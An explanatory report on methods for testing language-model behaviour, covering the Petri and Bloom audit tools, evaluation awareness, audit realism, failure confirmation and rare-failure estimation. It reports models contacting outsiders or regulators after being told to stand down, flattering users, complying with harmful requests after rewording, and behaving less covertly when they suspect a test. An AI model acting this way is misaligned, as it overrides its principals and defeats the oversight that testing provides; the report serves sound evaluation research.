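In one experiment, the researchers varied the scenario so that the right behavior changed. They placed models inside fictional organizations, gave them routine tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Models contacted outsiders less often when the organization's leaders weren't involved, which seems sensible. In another version, the organization had done nothing wrong. For example, it was releasing clean water into the ocean, and the files said that this was safe but that staff should keep it quiet. Models reported this less often than real wrongdoing, but some still did. Anthropic suggests that they were partly responding to the story's dramatic structure. Like changing a number in the pencil question, using a harmless version helps show when a model reacts to the form of a prompt and misses its content.

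### Measuring one chosen behavior

Petri is meant for exploration, so its results don't show how common a behaviour is across many similar situations. Bloom, by some of the same researchers, starts from a written description of a single behaviour. One model works out what the description covers and writes scenarios that might elicit the behaviour. Another plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores each transcript. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model.

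To test Bloom's scores, researchers instructed Claude models to show ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong, deliberately induced habits, but weaker habits that a model picked up in training may be harder to find.

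The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two best judges. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so it is uncertain which judge is better. The researchers had also refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which may have favoured them.

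A rank correlation also can't show whether the threshold is in the right place. If people score three transcripts 5, 6 and 7 and the judge scores them 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1, but the elicitation rate rises from a third to 100%. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores. The judge agreed with people most at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring for clear cases but less so for scores near 7.

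Across five runs of each scenario, the scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages. This is partly due to the limits of the scale, since an average of 1 is possible only if every score is 1. Groups of five altered versions of a scenario showed the same pattern. Only a comparison of the amount of variation in the two experiments could show whether altering a scenario affects the scores more than repeating it does.

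Results can depend heavily on which model plays the user. In tests for the growing-cheerfulness habit, the gap between the instructed and ordinary models was about 6 points with other models playing the user but only 1 point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate may therefore result from a poor choice of tester. Bloom is also poorly suited to an ordinary noise sweep because its conversations develop differently each time. It can repeat fixed single-turn prompts, but its creators recommend other methods for tests that change exactly one word.

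Both tools have changed since then. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Meridian Labs, a non-profit, took over Petri's development in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scores. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now generates seed instructions and judging criteria from a description and runs them through Petri. The 2025 agreement figures apply to the older judges and instructions, so anyone using the current version should score a new sample by hand.

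### Training a model to find the prompt

Petri and Bloom instruct existing models to write tests, but testers can also train a model for the job. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* (2023), Pfau, Infanger and colleagues trained a model on text with its tokens in reverse order, so that it starts from an output and predicts what came before it. Given an undesirable sentence, it can suggest prompts that might lead another model to write that sentence. It did this better than gradient-based methods, which require access to the target's weights. But the tester has to supply the output, and many behaviors, such as flattery, don't have a typical wording.

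In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models, called investigators, to search for prompts that produce a chosen behavior, such as made-up facts. The investigators learn to approximate a posterior distribution, meaning how likely each prompt is given that the behavior occurred. A trained investigator can propose prompts for a new case without starting the search over.

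Transluce has since trained similar agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards them when they succeed. According to its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents write realistic prompts for open models, including Llama and Qwen. The summary also describes the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet written criteria. A high bound shows that the behaviour is common enough to worry about, provided the judge applies the criteria correctly, but a low bound is not reassuring, because the agents may have missed the prompts that cause the behaviour.

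### When the model suspects a test

Models sometimes notice that a conversation is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this changes how they behave, it can distort any comparison between two wordings. Suppose a model flatters Mia 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of runs with a polished prompt and in 50% of runs with a misspelt one, which looks more like a message from a real person. The measured rates are:

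$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 16\% \qquad 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 25\%$$

The typos seem to increase flattery by 9 points, but only because they make the prompt look less like a test. Real users, whose messages don't look like tests, would get flattery 40% of the time, more often than in either test.

Prompts written by models are often easy to recognize. Anthropic found that the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the Petri auditor's user messages as in real ones, and that the auditor asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Rewriting a prompt can reduce such signs. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal values to score how realistic prompts appeared to it. They rewrote 371 role-playing prompts while trying to keep their meaning, which raised the average score by 30%.

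Outside testers can't see those internal values, so they mostly use two other measures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, when a model mentions a test without being asked, from prompted awareness, when the tester asks it to tell tests from real use. The two can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's results for two Claude models, in which unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, while the detection rate when testers asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Mentions alone would have suggested that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question itself may suggest to the model that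 it is being tested.

Examining the model's internal values doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal values, and none worked reliably. The symbol is also an imperfect guide to whether the model recognizes a safety test. When an instruction told the model which fictional product line it belonged to, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's exam questions but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. In real conversations from a public collection, the rate was 15%.

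Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and that adding it reduced such behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite other experiments on open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers. The size of the distortion probably depends on the model and the behavior, so a tester can't apply one standard correction.

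### Making audits more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised the seed instructions and added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Some models also took fewer unrequested actions, but this may not reflect better behaviour, because the revised scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among more ordinary material and some models apparently didn't notice them. The current version of Petri leaves the filter off by default.

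In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) have a copy of the target model criticize several drafts of each auditor message and pick the one most like real use. To measure realism, they show the target an audit and a real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is how often it chooses the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart.

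| Target model | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, refined audit | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Increased |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Increased |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Decreased |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Increased |

Even the refined audits are therefore easy to recognize in a side-by-side comparison. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the model that chose the most realistic drafts also judged the final transcripts. A realistic audit could still have a low win rate because its content is harmful. Anthropic notes that a model could assume the more harmful of two conversations is the test, and that Claude models often mistake real but harmful situations for evaluations.

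The last column is difficult to interpret because the refinement changed the scenarios as well as their realism. In standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it doesn't suspect a test. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work. The refined audits also followed their seed instructions less closely, but realism still improved in the audits that followed the instructions as well as before.

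Running the target inside the software its users have can also increase realism. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does this for coding agents such as Claude Code, with their real standing instructions and tools. In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because the AI Security Institute's evaluations include high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give a model yet.

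A tester who rewords a behavioral prompt should measure both how the target behaves and how test-like each version looks to it. If two versions look equally test-like but still produce different behavior over repeated runs, evaluation awareness is a less likely explanation for the difference. This awareness may also depend on the character the model is playing. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character written to be wary of exploitation commented most on the testing, though the experimenters ran each question only once per character.

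## Confirming a failure condition and estimating how often it occurs

A search program lists only prompts on which the model has failed at least once, so the list overstates how often the model fails on them. Suppose a program tries 2,000 prompts once each, and the target model fails on each one 5% of the time. The program will report about 100 failures. If the tester runs those 100 prompts again, the model will fail on only about 5, because its failure rate on each is still 5%.

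A search usually turns up a mixture of prompts that fail often and prompts that fail occasionally. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 prompts fail 80% of the time and the other 1,980 fail 5% of the time. The first run produces about 115 failures, 16 from the 20 bad prompts and 99 from the ordinary ones. When the tester reruns those 115, about 13 bad prompts and 5 ordinary ones fail again. One rerun raises the share of bad prompts on the list from 14% to about 72%.

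Ten reruns separate the two groups better. If the tester keeps only prompts that fail at least three of the ten reruns, about one of the 99 ordinary prompts will remain, while a prompt that fails half the time has a 95% chance of being kept. The original failure shouldn't count towards the three, because it is the reason the prompt is on the list.

Rerunning the same text can't show whether the failure depends on an incidental detail of it. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions for the open model Qwen3-32B and presented each with its answer options in four different orders. They read the answers from the model's token probabilities, without sampling, so rerunning a prompt would have given nearly the same result. In one analysis, 32 rewrites turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at least one order. Of these,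 28 did so in only one order and none in all four. A tester who kept the options in the same order could have reproduced any of these failures repeatedly without noticing that reordering the options usually removed it.

### From a failing prompt to a tested condition

To get from a list of failures to a failure condition, a tester can follow six steps:

1. Rerun each reported failure and drop the prompts that rarely fail again.
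2. Check the answer key for the rest, by having someone solve each question without seeing the recorded answer.
3. State the suspected condition in words, precisely enough for a stranger to sort new prompts by it.
4. Write held-out prompts that meet the condition, and matched prompts that don't but are otherwise as similar as possible.
5. Run both sets with the same settings, in mixed order, and score them without knowing which set each output came from.
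6. If the difference holds up, narrow the condition by changing one part of it at a time, with new prompts for each test.

The answer key needs checking because apparent failures caused by a wrong key usually recur when the prompts are rerun. Suppose 10 of the ordinary prompts in the mixed example have wrong keys, and the target model answers those questions correctly 95% of the time. The scorer will mark nearly all of these answers as failures in both runs. Wrong keys account for about 8% of the list after the first run and about a third of it after the second.

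For the third step, a tester can borrow a description from the clusters that Huang and colleagues build, since each one contrasts failures with nearby successes. Suppose the surviving prompts resemble the question about the night train, and the tester suspects that the model has trouble "when the clocks change between departure and arrival". A held-out prompt might be:

> A coach leaves at 23:40 and takes 4 hours and 10 minutes. At 02:00 during the journey, the clocks go back one hour. What time do the station clocks show when it arrives?

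The answer is 02:50. The matched prompt keeps the journey and the mention of a clock change, but moves the change to the night before:

> A coach leaves at 23:40 and takes 4 hours and 10 minutes. At 02:00 the night before, the clocks went back one hour. What time do the station clocks show when it arrives?

The answer to this one is 03:50. The tester should write such pairs from the description alone, because light edits of the original failures would test the neighbourhood that the search had already selected. The tester also needs to fix the number of pairs, the scorer and the wording of the condition before sending any pairs.

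### Working out the result

Suppose the tester writes 60 such pairs and runs every prompt once. The model fails on 21 of the 60 prompts with the condition and on 6 of the 60 without it, which is 35% against 10%. The difference and its 95% interval are:

$$(0.35 - 0.10) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{60} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{60}} \approx 0.25 \pm 0.14$$

The condition adds about 25 percentage points to the failure rate, with an interval from about 11 to 39 points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002. This is strong evidence that the condition has some effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain, since the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom.

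Because the prompts come in pairs, the tester can also count the pairs in which only one prompt failed. Suppose the model failed only on the prompt with the condition in 18 pairs, and only on the prompt without it in 3. If the condition made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. Running 60 different pairs once each is better than running six pairs ten times each, because the claim is about a kind of question, and six examples may not be typical of it.

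The two prompts in each pair differ only in when the clocks change, so this difference must have caused the extra failures, not the topic or length of the question. This conclusion depends on the matching, because if the tester had instead compared existing questions that mention clock changes with other travel questions, the first group might have been harder for other reasons.

The test does not show why the change of timing matters. A clock change during the journey also adds a step to the calculation, and the model may make more mistakes whenever there is an extra step. The tester could check this with a third set of questions in which the coach crosses into a time zone one hour behind, which requires the same subtraction without a clock change. If the model fails on about 35% of these too, the stated condition was too narrow, and "journeys with a one-hour correction" describes the weakness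 better. If it fails on about 10%, clock changes are a problem in themselves.

Each new version of the condition needs to be tested on fresh prompts, because picking the description with the best results on a single set of prompts is another form of search. Testing many versions also requires the correction for multiple tests described earlier.

The model answered 39 of the 60 questions correctly even with the condition present, so the condition doesn't guarantee a failure. Six failures occurred without it, so it isn't the only cause. The test covered only one model at one set of settings, on questions in one tester's style.

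If the test had found no difference, the tester could have ruled out only a large effect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference between 35% and 10% takes about 40 prompts in each group, and detecting a difference between 20% and 10% takes about 200.

### A search that ignored the answers

A tester can also confirm a prediction by fixing it before seeing any of the answers it predicts. Hu and colleagues did this with a numerical risk score for rewritten questions. The score combines three measurements from inside Qwen3-32B:

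- how far the correct answer leads its closest rival on the original question
- how much the rewrite changes the model's internal state at layer 52 of 64
- how much that change grows or shrinks by layer 54.

The researchers fitted the score to earlier failures and then froze it. They took 241 new questions from MMLU, all of which the model had answered correctly in their original form. A generator wrote natural-sounding rewrites, an automatic check removed those that seemed to alter the task, and the program kept four rewrites of each question for their high scores. In each of three further rounds, the generator wrote up to six variants of every rewrite still in the running, and the program again kept four per question. It scored 25,691 rewrites in all without using the model's answers to any of them. For comparison, the researchers set aside two low-scoring rewrites of each question. Only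 then did they look at the answers:

| Group | Rewrites | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring controls | 482 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Selected before the first round | 964 | 121 | 12.6% |
| Selected after round 1 | 964 | 151 | 15.7% |
| Selected after round 2 | 964 | 174 | 18.0% |
| Selected after round 3 | 964 | 193 | 20.0% |

The final selection failed eight times as often as the controls, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (interval about 13.5 to 21.7). The program made its selection before anyone knew the answers, so luck in earlier runs can't explain the gap. Hu and colleagues have therefore shown that the score predicts failures on new questions.

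The factor of eight exaggerates the benefit of searching, however, because it compares high-scoring rewrites with rewrites chosen for their low scores. Randomly chosen rewrites would have been a better baseline. The closest comparison is an earlier experiment in which the same model failed on 8.1% of rewrites of six published kinds, but that experiment used different rewrites of different questions.

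Some of the failures may also have occurred because rewriting changed what the questions meant. Later rounds rewrote earlier rewrites, so the meaning could drift at each step. A change in meaning would probably also change the model's internal state, and the score rises with the size of that internal change. The automatic check may have missed such cases, and no human independently audited the results.

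The search found no new reusable kind of failure. Before looking at the answers, Hu and colleagues grouped the rewrites into 12 clusters by type of edit, but no cluster supported a clear rule that held across questions. The leading clusters were tied to particular subject matter or mixed synonyms, changes of voice and general restructuring. The researchers declined to group the failures afterwards and present the result as a discovery. Fragile rewrites may have no surface feature in common, or the generator may never have written the right kind of rewrite. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

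An outside tester can't calculate this score, because two of its parts come from the model's internal states. But the tester can still use the same test design by replacing the score with a condition described in words. The tester labels each new prompt "likely to fail" or "unlikely to fail" and saves the labels before sending the prompts.

### From a failure rate to a frequency in use

A failure rate of 35% under a condition says little about how often users will meet the failure. Suppose the clock condition occurs in 0.2% of the requests that a travel assistant receives, and the model fails on 1% of all other requests. If $q$ is the share of requests with the condition, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the failure rates with and without it, then:

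$$\text{failures per million requests} = 10^6\,[\,q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0\,]$$

Of every million requests, 2,000 meet the condition, and 700 of those fail. The other 998,000 requests produce 9,980 failures. Requests that meet the condition therefore account for only about 7% of all failures, even though they are 35 times as likely to fail. If the developers reduced the failure rate for these requests to 1%, the overall rate would fall only from 1.07% to 1.00%.

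Rates measured during a search, such as those Huang and colleagues report, can't replace $r_1$ or $r_0$ in this formula, because the program concentrates on areas where it has already found failures. Hu and colleagues also warn that their figures don't show how common failures are among rewrites in general, because they picked rewrites from both ends of the risk scale.

The share $q$ has to be estimated from real requests. A developer can sample them from logs, while an outsider may have to rely on a public collection of conversations, whose users may differ from the product's. Rare conditions need large samples. If 10 of 5,000 sampled requests involve a clock change during a journey, the estimate is 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 0.37%. Even if the failure rate were exactly 35%, the number of failures per million requests could be between about 340 and 1,290. The failure rate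 is also uncertain, because 21 failures in 60 are compatible with rates from 24% to 48%, and real users may phrase such questions differently from the tester.

Labelling errors are another problem. If a model reads the logs and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary requests as clock questions, the false flags will outnumber the real cases by more than two to one. A person should check the flagged requests and also a sample of the unflagged ones, since the model may have missed some clock questions.

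### When a sample contains no failures

Sometimes a tester runs thousands of prompts and sees no failures. This doesn't make the failure rate zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

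If 3,000 requests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. At that limit, a service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million requests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that each request in the sample is an independent random draw from the requests the model will receive. Three thousand prompts written by one generator don't meet this assumption, and neither do 3,000 messages from a few hundred long conversations. Even a random sample can miss a rare condition. One that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 3,000.

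The scorer matters as well. If it recognizes only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Testing rare kinds of prompt more often than they occur, and then correcting for it, is usually cheaper than waiting for them to turn up. This is called importance sampling. If a prompt $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in use and probability $s(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate from $n$ prompts is:

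$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,\text{fail}(x_i)$$

Here fail$(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester of the travel assistant runs 200 prompts and makes half of them clock questions. Each clock question gets a weight of 0.002/0.5, or 0.004, so 35 failures among them add 35 × 0.004/200, or 0.07%. Each ordinary prompt gets a weight of about 2, so one failure among those 100 adds 1%. The total is 1.07%, which is correct. But the method measures failures precisely only where the tester expected them. With no failures among the ordinary prompts, the estimate would have been 0.07%, and with two it would have been 2.07%.

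Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, automated the choice of what to oversample, as part of a general problem they call low-probability estimation. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial input, such as random strings of English words. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens that were the model's top choice for the next token on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They established the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

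The importance-sampling methods used gradients, which show how each input token affects the target output, to favour inputs likely to produce that output. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. One version records the model's internal state for random inputs, splits each state into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by this recombination method. A simpler version of activation extrapolation, which uses a bell curve, was barely better than always guessing the same number.

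Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ with a measure that depends only on their ratio:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's outputs were adjusted with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester facing a real rare failure doesn't have.

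In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced this measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. They also tried a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a chance of one in 100 million becomes the product of eight chances of one in ten. When the measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method scored better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

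These experiments differ greatly from testing a commercial chatbot. The models are tiny, the inputs are artificial, the "failure" is a single token, and the specialized methods need access to the model's internals. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could simply filter it out.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers to estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful output. To get more harmful outputs, they altered the model's internal values so that it refused less often and sampled answers from this altered version. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance,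 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

The researchers also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely output, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests that never got a harmful answer would be flagged at least once. The large increases are believable, but the exact percentages are accurate only if the judge's false alarm rate is very low.

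Small changes in wording greatly affected the estimated failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 of these requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. The worst of 25 estimates is probably partly luck, but when the researchers sampled new answers to rewrites with high estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

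### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failing. Their method works as follows:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that it produces the unwanted behavior. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
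2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. In a set of 1,000, the highest score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest a one-in-100 event.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt fails 0.1% of the time and the one-in-1,000 prompt fails 1% of the time. The value of $-\ln p$ then falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

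| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

The same line can also forecast how many prompts will exceed a chosen failure rate, or the chance of at least one failure. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 prompts has a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

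The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability that the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

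The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which the researchers could read directly from the model. An outside tester would have to estimate it by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. A prompt that fails 0.1% of the time will usually produce no failures in 100 outputs, so the method suits outsiders only when the worst prompts in the sample already fail fairly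 often.

The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. This was easy to ensure when a single instruction generated all the requests for a substance, but real users vary more, and some may change their approach after a refusal.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one deliberately chosen example, a forecast made from 250 test prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

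Schwarzer and Niekum explain the errors mathematically. Chance in the test sample usually raises the forecast, at least with ten points and the usual way of assigning their rarity. If the true curve bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. But if the test sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast will tend to be too low, because the line describes only the other kinds. For example, a condition that occurs in one request in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in a test set of 1,000, but should appear about ten times in 100,000 requests. No method that uses only the ordinary prompts can correct for this unless their scores provide information about the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast, which only a developer can do.

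Angell and colleagues report a more favourable result, but their test was weaker than it seems. They estimated harm probabilities for 7,725 rewritten requests and used a random 30% to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so predicting its worst risks required little extrapolation. A random split also puts rewrites of the same request in both groups, so the first group was unlikely to be missing a whole kind of request. Holding out entire topics would have been a harder and more realistic test.

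A high forecast is a good reason to look for the dangerous prompts before release, but a low forecast offers little reassurance unless the test sample comes from real use and is large enough to include unusual requests.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a claimed failure condition only if they know how the tester found it and what the tester left out. A report should give:

- The exact model version and the dates of the runs. A product name is too vague, because a provider can change the model behind it.
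- All settings that could affect the output, including the temperature, any standing instructions, the reasoning setting, the available tools and the maximum length of an answer.
- The number of prompts tried, including those from abandoned searches, and how the tester chose them. "We found 18 failures" means one thing after 20 prompts and another after 2,000. The report should also list the conditions that the tester tested and rejected, and give the full text of the held-out and matched prompts.
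- The number of runs per prompt, with the search runs, reruns and held-out runs in separate totals.
- The scorer, including the rule or the judging model's version and instructions, and how often it agreed with people on a sample of both passes and failures.
- Every exclusion and the reason for it, such as invalid variants, refusals, interrupted runs and answers that the program couldn't read. If 15 of 60 outputs were unreadable and 9 of the other 45 were wrong, the failure rate is 20% without the unreadable outputs and 40% if they count as failures, so the report should give both.
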